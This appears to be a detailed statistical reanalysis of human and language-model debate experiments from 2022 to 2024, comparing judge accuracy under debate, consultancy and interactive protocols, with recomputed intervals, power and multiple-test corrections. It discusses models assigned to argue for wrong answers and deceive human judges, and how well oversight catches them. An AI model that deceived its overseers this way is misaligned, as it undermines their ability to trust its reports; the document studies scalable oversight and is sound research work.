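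Pooling the two rounds' final decisions gives a difference of −1.9 points, with an interval from −6.9 to 3.2. If clustering by judge and question doubled the variance, the upper limit would rise to about five points, roughly half the headroom. The study found no gain, but it can't rule out one that large, which would be useful. The abstract's conclusion that "debate is not a helpful format" for such questions is therefore too strong.

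The data also offer little support for a difference between the two rounds. Parrish and colleagues suggest that arguments may do harm when the stakes are low and have no effect when the stakes are high. After the counter-arguments, the effect of arguments differed between the rounds by 3.4 points, but the interval runs from about −7 to 13.5. The higher-stakes round also came later, when the judges had more practice.

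The effect of the counter-arguments alone looks closer to zero. Between the first and second decisions, accuracy among judges who read arguments fell by 0.4 points in one round and rose by 1.0 in the other. Accuracy among judges who saw only quotations changed by almost the same amounts. This comparison should be more precise than the others because the same judges reconsidered the same questions, but calculating its interval would require knowing how many judges changed their minds in each direction.

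### Why the arguments may not have helped

Sampling error and limited room for improvement could be enough to explain why the two-turn study found no gain. They can't explain the one-turn study's result, which must come from the task, the judges or the arguments.

Poorly written arguments seem unlikely to explain the lack of gain. For four randomly chosen stories in the two-turn study, members of the research team rated the arguments and counter-arguments from 1 to 10, and the averages were all above 7. They judged that 90% of counter-arguments for correct answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the argument they were meant to rebut. Time pressure doesn't look like the main problem either. In a pilot for the one-turn study, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds produced almost the same accuracy, and in the main experiment the median judge who was shown arguments finished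 in 57 seconds.

Michael and colleagues, including Bowman, later found 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy. They pointed to differences between their design and that of the 2022 studies. Their judges never saw the story, whereas the earlier judges could skim it and may have paid little attention to the arguments. Their debates continued until the judge was satisfied, so a debater always had to expect another challenge. Their judges could also question the debaters.

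There is fairly good evidence that skimming the story made the arguments redundant. In the one-turn study, judges who had 90 seconds with the story and no arguments scored about 15 to 19 points above chance. In a survey of 91 of that study's judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them, and judges who said they read the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them. Judges in the two-turn study had up to five minutes per decision, not the 90 seconds with the story that Michael and colleagues report for both earlier studies, so any such effect should have been even stronger there.

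The case for longer debates is weaker. Adding a round of counter-arguments made no visible difference in the 2022 studies, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that a model judge was equally accurate after one turn and after two. But these experiments fixed the length in advance, so they could not test whether the prospect of another round would discourage a debater from lying in an open-ended debate. The 2022 studies also did not let judges ask questions, so they provide no evidence on whether questions help.

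Some questions may be poorly suited to debate of any length. In the discussion under Bowman's post, Beth Barnes, who had run earlier debate experiments on long texts, reported that human debaters often can't say why a passage seems to imply something, because their impression comes from style and word choice, which are hard to quote. She guessed that the lack of back-and-forth was the bigger problem in the one-turn study. But the researchers who rated the two-turn arguments had a similar problem with questions about, for example, a story's mood, where both answers were defensible but one was better. Such questions lower the ceiling and make the debate harder to judge.

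Michael and colleagues also compared debate with a different baseline, which complicates their explanation. The 2022 studies tested whether arguments add anything to quotations chosen by both sides. The 2023 study compared two opposing speakers with a single speaker who is wrong half the time, and had no condition with quotations alone. Both results could hold for the same questions and judges if most of the benefit of an opponent comes from the evidence the opponent provides.

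## Human debaters against single consultants in the 2023 New York University study

Michael and colleagues found that judges answered correctly 84% of the time after debates between humans and 74% of the time with a single human consultant, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). A ten-point gain would be useful if it is real, but the estimate comes from only 250 decisions, and one more wrong decision in a debate would have made the difference non-significant.

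### People who both argued and judged

The 19 participants served as both speakers and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' training in Jewish legal argument. They could not see who else was in a session until it ended, but they knew whether they were judging a debate or a consultancy. Since about a third of them were also working on the study, their expectations may have influenced the results.

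At the start of a session, the judge stated a probability for each answer. In a debate, both speakers wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns. Each turn allowed 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. After every round, the judge could comment, ask questions and revise the probabilities, then either stop or pay a small penalty to continue. The researchers ranked judges by their average score:

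score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

A judge who stopped immediately at 50% would score −1. A judge who ended up 99% sure would score close to zero if right and about −6.6 if wrong, so judges did best by reporting their confidence honestly.

A question about the story "The Cool War" shows how an opponent can help the judge. A Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans, and the judge has to decide whether he wants to use them as scapegoats or to make trouble for the Americans. In the debate, the judge's probability for the correct answer, scapegoats, dropped from 50% to 30% after the opening statements. It rose to 99% after the honest debater quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. In the consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer and quoted Pashkov welcoming "any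 disturbance close to the United States". With no opponent to bring up the invoice, the judge got the question wrong. Michael and colleagues say they cherry-picked these transcripts, so the example doesn't show how often an opponent helps.

The study also used GPT-4, then a leading language model, as a speaker. Together with the human sessions, this made four conditions and 413 sessions, all with human judges:

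| Condition | Sessions | Correct | Accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 130 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 71 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 68 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 61 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The paper gives percentages rather than the number of correct decisions, but the numbers can be worked out from them. In three conditions, only one whole number rounds to the reported percentage. In human debate, both 129 and 130 correct decisions round to 84%, but the percentages given for each type of mistake fit 24 mistakes and not 25, so 130 decisions were correct. Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) released the underlying sessions in *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"*, so these numbers could be checked directly.

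In the three conditions other than human debate, the average judge would have scored higher by declaring 50% at the start and stopping. Overconfidence explains part of these low scores, because the scoring rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

Debates also needed fewer rounds than consultancies, and this difference is much more certain than the one in accuracy (p < 0.0001). The paper describes debates as 68% as long as consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds, but debaters wrote more per round than consultants. Multiplying average rounds by average characters per round suggests that debates contained nearly 90% as much text from the speakers as consultancies did.

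### The ten-point gain recomputed

Judges were correct in 130 of 154 debates and 71 of 96 consultancies, a gain of 10.5 percentage points for debate. The standard error is 5.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 21 points. The usual test for two proportions gives p = 0.043, in line with the published figure. The test is significant even though the interval reaches zero because its standard error is calculated as if both protocols had the same accuracy, which makes it slightly smaller here.

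Several small changes would raise the p-value above 0.05. If judges had been wrong in one more debate, it would have been 0.059, and if they had been right in one more consultancy, 0.066. A continuity correction, which some statistical software applies by default, raises it to 0.063. A table in the appendix also counts 155 human debates instead of 154, and if the judge was wrong in the extra debate, including it would raise the p-value to 0.056.

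The evidence for a gain is about as strong at 0.059 as at 0.043, so none of these changes would show that debate doesn't help, but they do show that "significant" is too definite a description of the result. The data are moderate evidence that debate works better than consultancy, and its advantage could be negligible or very large.

The study was also too small to detect most plausible gains reliably. If consultancy accuracy is really 74%, these sample sizes give 80% power only for gains of at least about 14.5 points, which is almost four-fifths of the gap between 74% and the 92.5% ceiling. If debate really closed half of that gap, the study had about a 40% chance of finding a significant effect. Because an observed gain below about 10 points would not have been significant, the published gain of 10.5 points is more likely to be too high than too low.

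A study would need about 256 sessions in each condition to have 80% power to detect a true rise from 74% to 84%. That many would be hard to collect with this design, because a single judgment may require two or three people to exchange messages over several rounds. Michael and colleagues report that nearly a year passed between their first pilots and their final results.

### Judges, questions and dates

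The test treats all 250 decisions as independent, but the same people judged many sessions. The mix of judges also changed over the months, so debate could have looked better because stronger judges handled more of the debates. To check this, Michael and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model that lets each judge's skill vary by condition. The difference between human debate and human consultancy remained significant (p = 0.0487). A typical judge's estimated accuracy was about 86% in debate and 75% in consultancy.

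Differences between judges are therefore unlikely to explain the gain. But the model has no terms for the question, the story or the speakers. The speakers could matter a good deal in consultancy, where a few skilled liars could lower accuracy over many sessions. A design effect of just 1.07 would raise the simple p-value above 0.05.

The researchers tested whether the question or story affected correctness by comparing the variance in correctness within each question and story with the overall variance. If some questions were much easier than others, correctness should vary less among decisions on the same question. The variance was lower only for consultancies grouped by story, and only slightly (0.19 against 0.20). This is evidence against very strong clustering, but it can't rule out the small amount that would matter here, because there were on average only about one and a half human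 sessions per question and two or three per story.

The timing of data collection is harder to correct for. The researchers collected data from February to August 2023, but they developed the consultancy baseline only in June and added the AI speakers in July. Judges therefore had more general experience when they judged their first consultancies, which should have raised their accuracy. But they were used to debates and still learning how to question a single speaker who might be lying. In feedback sessions, participants shared tactics such as demanding longer quotations and asking for evidence against the other answer. Judges' accuracy in consultancy might have risen further with practice. Neither of the published checks adjusts for the date. Comparing consultancies only with debates from June onwards would be fairer, but would leave a smaller sample and an even wider interval.

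### One planned comparison or six

Four conditions allow six pairwise comparisons. The table shows all of them, calculated from the reconstructed counts:

| Comparison | Difference in points (95% interval) | p-value | Holm-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate − human consultancy | 10.5 (0.0 to 20.9) | 0.043 | 0.26 |
| Human debate − AI debate | 6.3 (−4.1 to 16.7) | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| AI consultancy − human consultancy | 6.3 (−6.2 to 18.8) | 0.33 | 1.00 |
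| Human debate − AI consultancy | 4.2 (−6.5 to 14.8) | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| AI debate − human consultancy | 4.2 (−8.1 to 16.5) | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| AI debate − AI consultancy | −2.1 (−14.6 to 10.4) | 0.74 | 1.00 |

None of the differences is significant after the Holm correction. The main result would need a p-value below 0.0083, and its p-value from the mixed-effects model is also too high. Even after correcting for only two tests, debate against consultancy for human speakers and the same comparison for GPT-4, the main result would not be significant, with an adjusted p-value of 0.086.

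Correcting for six tests is arguably too strict, because the study had one central question, and comparisons such as human debate against AI consultancy were of little interest. Michael and colleagues present human debate against human consultancy as their main test throughout the paper, and their appendix describes an early internal pilot of both protocols. If they had committed to that main test before seeing the results, it would need no correction.

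However, the paper mentions no preregistered plan or target sample size. The researchers chose consultancy as the baseline in June, after collecting human debates for about four months, and participants learned the correct answer after each debate. The researchers could not have known how the main consultancies would turn out, so their choice need not have biased the comparison. They also say they collected as much data as practical limits allowed, which makes it less likely that they stopped as soon as the result became significant. This evidence makes it reasonable to accept the human comparison as the main one, but the uncorrected p-value deserves less confidence than it would in a preregistered study.

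### Honest and dishonest consultants

Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, so judges were right in 60% of those sessions. If about half the consultants were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges were right about 88% of the time with honest ones, slightly more often than in debate. Judges' lower accuracy in consultancy would then come entirely from the sessions in which the consultant had to lie.

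The researchers read the transcripts that ended in wrong decisions. In 13 of the 25 consultancies where the judge decided wrongly, the judge had failed to get a crucial piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent with access to the story could have supplied it. Debate should prevent this kind of mistake, which is the best reason to believe that the gain is real despite the marginal p-value. However, the researchers knew which protocol each transcript came from and had to decide for themselves what counted as crucial.

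Debate's advantage over single consultants could disappear if the consultants were honest more often. A judge who always believed a consultant who was right 84% of the time would be as accurate as the judges in human debate.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) objects to using judge accuracy to compare debate with consultancy. It proposes measuring how much more readily judges believe honest speakers than dishonest ones, as the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. This measure is equivalent to accuracy in debate but not in consultancy, and the paper concludes that earlier comparisons with consultancy were incorrect. Using the shares of sessions won as rough probabilities gives log(0.84) − log(0.16) = 1.7 for human debate and log(0.88) − log(0.40) = 0.8 for human consultancy. Debate stays ahead, so in this study the objection affects only the size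 of its advantage.

### Whether skill helps debate and hurts consultancy

Michael and colleagues also report that judges' accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy when skilled human speakers replaced GPT-4. If this pattern continued as AI systems became more persuasive, debate would become more useful and relying on a single adviser would become more dangerous.

Judges were 6.3 points more accurate in human debates than in AI debates, and 6.3 points less accurate in human consultancies than in AI consultancies. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own, because zero is well inside both intervals.

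The proper test compares the gain from debate with human speakers (10.5 points) to the gain with GPT-4 (−2.1 points). The difference is 12.6 points, with a standard error of √(5.3² + 6.4²) = 8.3 points, a 95% interval from about −4 to 29 points, and p = 0.13. These results weakly support the claim but are also compatible with debate helping equally with human and GPT-4 speakers. The GPT-4 result also shouldn't be read as evidence that AI debate fails, because its interval extends up to a gain of 10 points, about the size of the gain in the human sessions.

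The evidence is stronger for a narrower claim, that people defended wrong answers better than GPT-4 did. Judges were right 87% of the time with dishonest AI consultants and 60% of the time with dishonest human ones. If consultants in both groups were honest half the time, p would be about 0.007 for this difference. This is one of several ways to divide the data, so the p-value needs some allowance for multiple tests. But the gap is large, and it fits the participants' advice to ask an AI speaker about the other answer, because its reply often revealed that it was defending the wrong one.

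GPT-4's weakness at lying complicates the claim about skill. Judges were less accurate when the AI consultant was honest (74%) than when it was dishonest, perhaps because a clumsy lie is easy to recognise while an honest speaker can never fully remove suspicion. Michael and colleagues suggest that training GPT-4 to be helpful and honest may have made it a weak liar. The model was also poor at finding evidence. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human speakers, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repeated. Human and AI speakers therefore differed in several ways.

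Later work at the university ran into the same problem. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which people who could not program judged questions about code. The researchers abandoned the project in that form, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. With arguments that weak, the experiments would mostly have measured how easily people notice bad lies.

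A cleaner test would vary skill among speakers of the same kind. *NYU Debate Training Update* describes experiments in which researchers varied the skill of model debaters by changing the model, its training and the number of candidate arguments generated for each speech. In the preliminary results, judges were more accurate when the debaters were more skilled. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that training debaters to win also made judges more accurate. Both studies used a language model as the judge. Khan and colleagues also found higher judge accuracy with more persuasive debaters. These later results make the claim about debate more plausible than the 2023 data alone do.

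The mistakes in the human debates are only weak evidence that judges would be more accurate with more skilled debaters. In 11 of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to make good use of the available evidence. Michael and colleagues argue that more skilled debaters would avoid such mistakes, but they acknowledge that a more skilled liar would also find better arguments. Missed opportunities by the dishonest side are harder to spot, because the researchers would have to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

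### The 92.5% ceiling and the best judges

After each debate, the debaters rated whether the answer marked as correct was in fact correct, from 1 (definitely wrong) to 5 (definitely right), with 3 for a question that could go either way. They gave a 3 in 10% of cases, a 2 in 1% and a 1 in 2%. Michael and colleagues counted each 3 as a 50% chance of a correct decision, which lowers the ceiling on accuracy by five points. The ratings of 1 and 2 lower it further, to about 92.5%.

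This estimate is rough. If both debaters rated all 154 debates, sampling error alone would be about two points either way. The calculation also seems to treat a rating of 4 as certainly correct, which could make the ceiling slightly too high.

There are better reasons to think it is too low. Judges can sometimes guess the intended answer to a faulty question. Also, half the raters had just spent a debate arguing against the marked answer, which may have made them more willing to call it disputable.

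The list of mistakes also suggests that faulty and ambiguous questions lowered accuracy by less than 7.5 points. A loss that large would mean 11 or 12 wrong decisions in 154 debates, but the researchers blamed a bad question, at least in part, for only three. They blamed subtle differences in meaning for two more and an answer that the text only implied for one. Even if all six problems occurred in different debates, unclear questions would explain wrong decisions in only about 4% of debates, and the ceiling would be about 96%. With only the three bad questions, it would be about 98%. This check is also approximate, because a judge can go wrong on an ambiguous question without anyone listing the ambiguity as the cause.

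If the best possible accuracy was 92.5%, debate closed 56% of the gap between consultancy and that ceiling. If it was 98%, debate closed 43%. Judges had room to improve under either ceiling, since the interval for human debate runs from 79% to 90%. The small number of judgments was a more serious problem than the ceiling, unlike in the two-turn study of 2022.

It is less clear whether accuracy could be raised further. In eight of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in such cases. If that had corrected all eight, accuracy would have reached 90%. But in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk given a few weeks after the paper appeared, Bowman (2023) pointed out that participants had already practised for months, and he thought there might be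 few easy improvements left on these questions.

Two of the best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, so perfect scores were achievable on those debates. This is only weak evidence that much higher accuracy is possible more generally, because the researchers picked out these judges after seeing the results, and some judges will have a perfect record by luck. Even for two judges chosen in advance, 36 correct decisions out of 36 would be compatible with a true accuracy of 90%. If their true accuracy were 92.5%, they would have about a 6% chance of making no mistakes, and the chance that some pair of judges would make none is higher.

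The paper also reports that every judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time, but ranking judges by their results always makes the top half look good. The mixed-effects model better estimates how much judges really differed because it allows for luck. Its estimates imply that about two-thirds of judges had true accuracies between 79% and 90% in human debate. A careful judge probably does better than average, but the perfect scores are weak evidence that training or selection could bring other judges close to 100%.

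## Model debaters against model consultants in the 2024 study with 953 human judgments

Khan and colleagues also compared debate with consultancy, but they used language models as the speakers and collected almost four times as many human judgments as Michael and colleagues. Debate's ten-point advantage was about as large as in the 2023 study with human speakers, and the evidence for it is much stronger. But Khan and colleagues tested static and interactive protocols separately, and their interactive result is as fragile as the 2023 result.

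### Judges, questions and models

The researchers hired 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, an annotation platform, at $35 an hour. The recruits spent a week on 24 easy questions, seeing the right answer after each, and a second week on 24 hard questions without feedback. The researchers then dropped the quarter who agreed least with the other judges, and anyone who wrote poor explanations, which left 21. They didn't select on accuracy because they wanted a procedure that would also work where nobody has an answer key. But agreement ranked the judges almost exactly as accuracy did, so the selection still favoured accurate judges and probably left less room for accuracy to improve.

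The main experiment ran for four weeks from 20 December 2023. GPT-4-Turbo, then among the strongest models available and now several generations old, played every debater and consultant. For each turn it wrote 16 candidate arguments, and another copy, which could not see the story, picked the most persuasive. Every debate or consultancy had three rounds. In the interactive protocols, the human judge could comment or ask questions between rounds. In the static protocols, the judge read a finished transcript, which for consultancy included questions that GPT-4-Turbo had asked the consultant.

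Each of the 47 test questions came from a different story. Every judge received each question once, under one of four protocols, and the researchers varied which protocol went with which question from judge to judge, so all four protocols covered the same questions. A complete set from the 21 judges would have been 987 judgments, and the researchers collected 953. Each question received between four and eight judgments under each protocol, about five on average.

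This design avoids several weaknesses of the 2023 study. The protocols ran over the same weeks, so judges had equal practice with each. Every judge handled roughly equal numbers of debates and consultancies. Each judgment used a newly generated transcript, so one unusually good or clumsy argument could affect only one decision.

### Accuracy under the four protocols

Khan and colleagues show the accuracy of each protocol in a chart, but their printed figures are enough to estimate it. Judges were wrong 161 times, in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, and were equally accurate in static and interactive debate. The researchers report p = 0.001 for static debate against static consultancy and p = 0.048 for the interactive pair, which indicates how the consultancy mistakes divide between the two. The following counts fit all of these figures closely, assuming that the judgments split evenly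 among the protocols:

| Protocol | Wrong judgments | Accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Static debate | 29 of 238 | 88% (84 to 92) |
| Static consultancy | 58 of 238 | 76% (70 to 81) |
| Interactive debate | 29 of 238 | 88% (84 to 92) |
| Interactive consultancy | 45 of 238 | 81% (76 to 86) |

The true counts may differ by a few. On these estimates, debate gains 12.2 points in the static version (95% interval 5.3 to 19.0) and 6.7 points in the interactive version (0.2 to 13.2). The combined gain is 9.5 points (4.7 to 14.2), with a p-value of about 0.0001.

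The paper doesn't name the test that produced its two p-values. An ordinary test of two proportions, which treats every judgment as independent, gives 0.0006 and 0.043 for the counts above, close to the published values. With a much larger standard error, the same p-values would require bigger gains than the published error rates allow. The variance the researchers used can't have been more than about 1.5 times the variance in this simple test, so they probably corrected little or not at all for judgments that share a question or judge.

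The researchers also read the transcript behind every wrong judgment. In 74% of the wrong consultancy judgments, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. That is about 76 mistakes in roughly 238 consultancies with a dishonest consultant, so judges were right in at most 68% of these sessions. With honest consultants they must have been right at least 89% of the time, which is as good as debate. As in 2023, the whole advantage of debate comes from the sessions with a dishonest consultant. In debates, the most common problem was the honest debater's poor choice of quotations, which contributed to 67% of the mistakes.

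In the 2023 study, judges were 2.1 points less accurate in debate than in consultancy when the model was GPT-4. The 2024 study's estimate of the gain from debate is 11.6 points higher, but the 2023 estimate is so imprecise that the interval for this difference runs from about −2 to 25. Sampling error could therefore explain much of the disagreement. The choice of model could also contribute, since GPT-4-Turbo with 16 attempts per turn was probably a better debater than plain GPT-4, and a better liar as a consultant.

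### Two tests or four

If the set contains only the two comparisons of debate with consultancy, both pass the Holm correction. The static p-value of 0.001 is below the first threshold of 0.025, and the interactive p-value of 0.048 is just below the second threshold of 0.05.

The paper also draws a conclusion about whether interaction helps, which adds two comparisons: static against interactive debate, and static against interactive consultancy. The first shows no difference, and the second has a p-value of about 0.15 on the estimated counts. With four tests, the static gain is still significant, because its p-value of 0.001 is below 0.0125. The interactive gain is not significant, because its p-value is above the new threshold of 0.0167.

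| Comparison | p-value | Holm-adjusted, two tests | Holm-adjusted, four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static debate − static consultancy | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Interactive debate − interactive consultancy | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.14 |
| Static consultancy − interactive consultancy | about 0.15 | – | about 0.3 |
| Static debate − interactive debate | about 1 | – | 1 |

Adding comparisons that show little or no difference makes the correction harsher for the interactive gain, but adding other tests may not. If the researchers had added only a comparison between debate and unaided judges, its tiny p-value would have passed first, and the threshold for the interactive gain would still have been 0.05.

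Treating the two comparisons as a set is reasonable for the claim that debate beats consultancy. In their list of experiments, Khan and colleagues say the final one was meant to "get statistically significant results across all protocols", which suggests that they had both comparisons in mind. But they published this list with the results, so it can't substitute for a preregistered plan. Each judge did have a fixed batch of 47 questions, which makes it unlikely that the researchers stopped collecting data when the results looked favorable.

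Even in the smaller set, one more wrong judgment in interactive debate would have raised the interactive result's p-value to about 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers attributed about two of the wrong judgments in debates to accidents, in which the judge's written explanation supported one answer but the judge selected the other. The interactive gain still shouldn't be dismissed, because it is in the same direction as the static gain. The two gains differ by 5.5 points with a standard error of 4.8, so there is little evidence that debate helps less when judges can ask questions. The combined gain is the better summary of the study, and it remains significant after correction for any reasonable number of tests.

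### Judgments on the same question

With five judgments per question under each protocol, the design effect could be substantial, though using the same questions in all four protocols offsets part of it. If *m* is the number of judgments per question and protocol, and *s* is the share of the variance between questions that both protocols have in common, the variance of the gain changes by a factor of:

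1 + ICC × (*m* − 1 − *m* × *s*)

If each question is as hard in debate as in consultancy, *s* is 1 and the factor falls to 1 − ICC, slightly below its value in the simple formula. If a question's difficulty in debate is unrelated to its difficulty in consultancy, *s* is 0 and the full design effect applies.

Khan and colleagues don't report an ICC, but their experiments with group decisions allow a rough estimate. When they combined up to six judgments on the same question, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. If judges' mistakes were unrelated, a simple majority of six, with ties broken at random, would be right almost 99% of the time. An ICC of 0.1 would reduce that to about 96%, and an ICC of 0.2 to about 94%. Weighting by confidence probably improved accuracy, so the ICC could be somewhat higher than a comparison with these simple-majority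 figures suggests, and values of 0.1 to 0.2 seem plausible.

The table shows how the published p-values would change if they came from a test that ignored clustering:

| ICC for questions | Share of question differences common to both protocols | Static p-value | Interactive p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.001 | 0.048 |
| 0.1 | All | 0.0005 | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | Half | 0.002 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | None | 0.006 | 0.096 |
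| 0.2 | All | 0.0002 | 0.027 |
| 0.2 | Half | 0.004 | 0.084 |
| 0.2 | None | 0.015 | 0.14 |

The static gain is significant throughout, but the interactive gain is significant only if about four-fifths or more of the differences between questions are common to debate and consultancy. That seems optimistic, since a question can be easy in debate because one quotation settles it, yet hard in consultancy because a dishonest consultant will never mention that quotation. The researchers saw much more variation between questions when the consultant was dishonest than when it was honest.

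The judgments are also clustered by judge. Each judge worked under every protocol, so differences in general ability mostly cancel, but accuracy with dishonest consultants varied widely from judge to judge, and that variation does not cancel. A pessimistic calculation for the combined gain of 9.5 points might assume an ICC of 0.1 for questions and 0.05 for judges, with no cancellation at all. The variance would then triple, and the p-value would rise from 0.0001 to about 0.02. Debate's overall advantage over consultancy therefore doesn't depend on treating the judgments as independent.

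Six judges together can match the answer key up to 98% of the time without reading the story, so very few of the 47 keys can be wrong or arbitrary. The researchers had already removed many faulty questions by requiring the key to match the question writer's own answer and by checking every pair of answers by hand. The ceiling for these questions is therefore well above the 89% they cite for readers with the text.

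### Seven earlier experiments

Before the main experiment, Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller ones between 9 November and mid-December 2023, with 2,362 judgments on 144 questions. One included only debates, and in each of the other six, judges were more accurate in debate than in consultancy. If debate had no advantage, this would happen by chance one time in 64.

These experiments are replications across questions, since no story appeared twice, but they are weaker as replications across judges because the researchers used the same pool of people throughout. The first experiment used an earlier version of GPT-4 and did not select among candidate arguments, and the next few tried new prompts and ways of choosing arguments. Starting with the sixth experiment, the researchers gave consultants twice the debaters' word limit to check whether debate had been winning because its transcripts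 were longer. Debate still won in the sixth experiment, which makes its 318 judgments more informative than the larger experiments before it.

The researchers used earlier results to design the final experiment, but this does not invalidate its p-values. A lucky result in November could have led them to keep a bad prompt, but it could not have made that prompt succeed again on 47 new questions. Pooling the earlier and final data into one test would be more doubtful, because the researchers looked at the results repeatedly and changed the protocols in between. The paper plots all 3,315 judgments together, and the pattern is similar. If the combined gain is about ten points, its simple margin of error would be roughly 2.6 points either way, ignoring the clustering and the changes in design.

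The development phase affects how large the gain is more than whether there is one. The researchers chose their most optimised speakers for the final experiment. In their earlier tests with model judges, accuracy fell when consultants became more persuasive and rose when debaters did, so this choice probably widened the gap. The ten-point gain is for a capable model trying hard to persuade, which is the situation that worries safety researchers, and it might be smaller with a less optimised model.

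### The unaided baseline came from other questions

The 28-point gain over unaided judges is the largest in the paper, but its 60% baseline comes from the separate experiment on 24 other questions. That experiment began on 10 January 2024 and collected 480 judgments. Both experiments used the same rules to select questions, but the answers in one set could still be easier to guess from the wording.

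The margin of error on the 60% is much wider than the plus or minus 4.4 points that 480 independent judgments would give, because each question had 20 judgments and people guessing from the same wording tend to guess alike. An intraclass correlation of 0.2 would give a design effect of 4.8 and a margin of nearly ten points either way.

The same assumption lets us estimate how much of the 28-point gain could come from the difference in questions. If the ICC is 0.2 and both sets are random draws from the same pool, the true unaided accuracies on 24 and 47 questions would typically differ by five or six points, and rarely by more than 11. Even if the debate questions were 11 points easier, debate would still add 17 points. If hunches agreed so strongly that the ICC was 0.5, the difference could reach about 17 points, which would still leave a gain of 11.

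Some direct evidence also suggests that the main test questions were not unusually easy to guess. Language models can answer a question again without remembering it, so the researchers could test unaided models on the human test questions. The models scored 48%, about the same as guessing. However, people may notice hints in the wording that a model misses, and with 47 questions the margin of error is about 14 points.

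Debate accuracy also varies with the questions. In the experiments with GPT-4 models, judges' accuracy in static debate ranged from 86% to 92%, partly because the protocols changed and partly because the questions did. This range is small compared with the 28-point gain over unaided judges, but it matters more for the paper's comparison of strong and weak debaters. In a separate experiment with 519 judgments on 32 other questions, people were less accurate when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 debated. Accuracy with either model was lower than in every experiment with GPT-4 debaters, so an unlucky set of questions probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The size of the difference is uncertain for the same reason as the size of the gain over unaided judges.

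## Whether judges' questions help when accuracy is already 88%

In the 2024 study, judges were right 88% of the time both in static debate and in interactive debate, where they could ask questions. Khan and colleagues took this as a sign that judges' questions do not help when the speakers know something the judge doesn't. The result surprised them because questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. Michael and colleagues had credited their own positive result partly to judges' questions. But judges who already get 88% right have little room to improve, and the 2024 study had too few judgments to detect a small improvement reliably.

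### How large a benefit the study could have missed

Judges made about 29 mistakes in roughly 238 judgments under each version. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.878 × 0.122 / 238) = 0.030, or 3.0 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from −5.9 to 5.9 points. The data are therefore compatible with judges' questions reducing or increasing the number of mistakes by almost half.

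The minimum detectable effect is about 7.1 points, which would mean raising accuracy to 95% and preventing about three mistakes in five.

Clustering probably changes these figures very little, because both versions used the same 47 questions and a question that is hard in static debate is probably hard in interactive debate too. If the intraclass correlation is 0.1 and at least half of the variation between questions is common to both versions, the margin is between 5.6 and 6.3 points.

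The first of the seven earlier experiments also included both versions. If its 567 judgments split evenly among the four protocols, adding them would narrow the margin to about 4.7 points. But this would mix two generations of debaters, and the combined data would still be consistent with questions preventing more than a third of mistakes.

### Where the ceiling lies

A missed benefit of five or six points is plausible only if accuracy could have risen that much. Khan and colleagues did not measure the ceiling by giving people the full stories, but took the 89% from Pang and colleagues as a lower bound. That figure is imprecise because the published percentages imply that only about 160 of the 367 test questions were hard, which gives a margin of error of nearly five points either way. A language model that read the full stories scored 92.5% on questions chosen by Khan and colleagues' rules,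 which happens to match the ceiling estimated in the New York University study.

Groups of up to six judges reached a combined accuracy of 95–98% in debate, higher than any of these figures. A single judge might be unable to reach 98%, because each member of a group had read different arguments and quotations about the same question. The researchers also tried four ways of combining votes, and the best of several results tends to overstate accuracy.

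Their analysis of mistakes gives another estimate. In 26% of wrong debate judgments, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. Better questions from judges might not have helped in these cases. Depending on how much the two groups overlap, they account for 26–40% of mistakes, or about three to five points of accuracy. That suggests a ceiling of 95–97% for one judge and one debate, though some of these mistakes also had other causes and might have been avoidable.

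The table shows how much the finding of no difference can tell us under each ceiling, assuming independent judgments and 88% accuracy in static debate:

| Ceiling | Headroom | Power if questions close all of it | Power if questions close half of it | Largest benefit within the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 1 point | 6% | 5% | All the headroom |
| 92.5% | 4.5 points | 38% | 12% | All the headroom |
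| 95% | 7 points | 79% | 24% | 84% of the headroom |
| 98% | 10 points | 99% | 46% | 59% of the headroom |
| 100% | 12 points | Over 99% | 63% | 49% of the headroom |

If the accuracy ceiling is 89% or 92.5%, the study could not distinguish perfect questioning from useless questioning. If the ceiling is 98%, the result rules out perfect questioning, but the study would probably miss questioning that closed half the gap to that ceiling. The evidence favours a ceiling of 95% or more, so the result counts against a very large benefit, but it doesn't support the general claim that interaction fails to improve accuracy.

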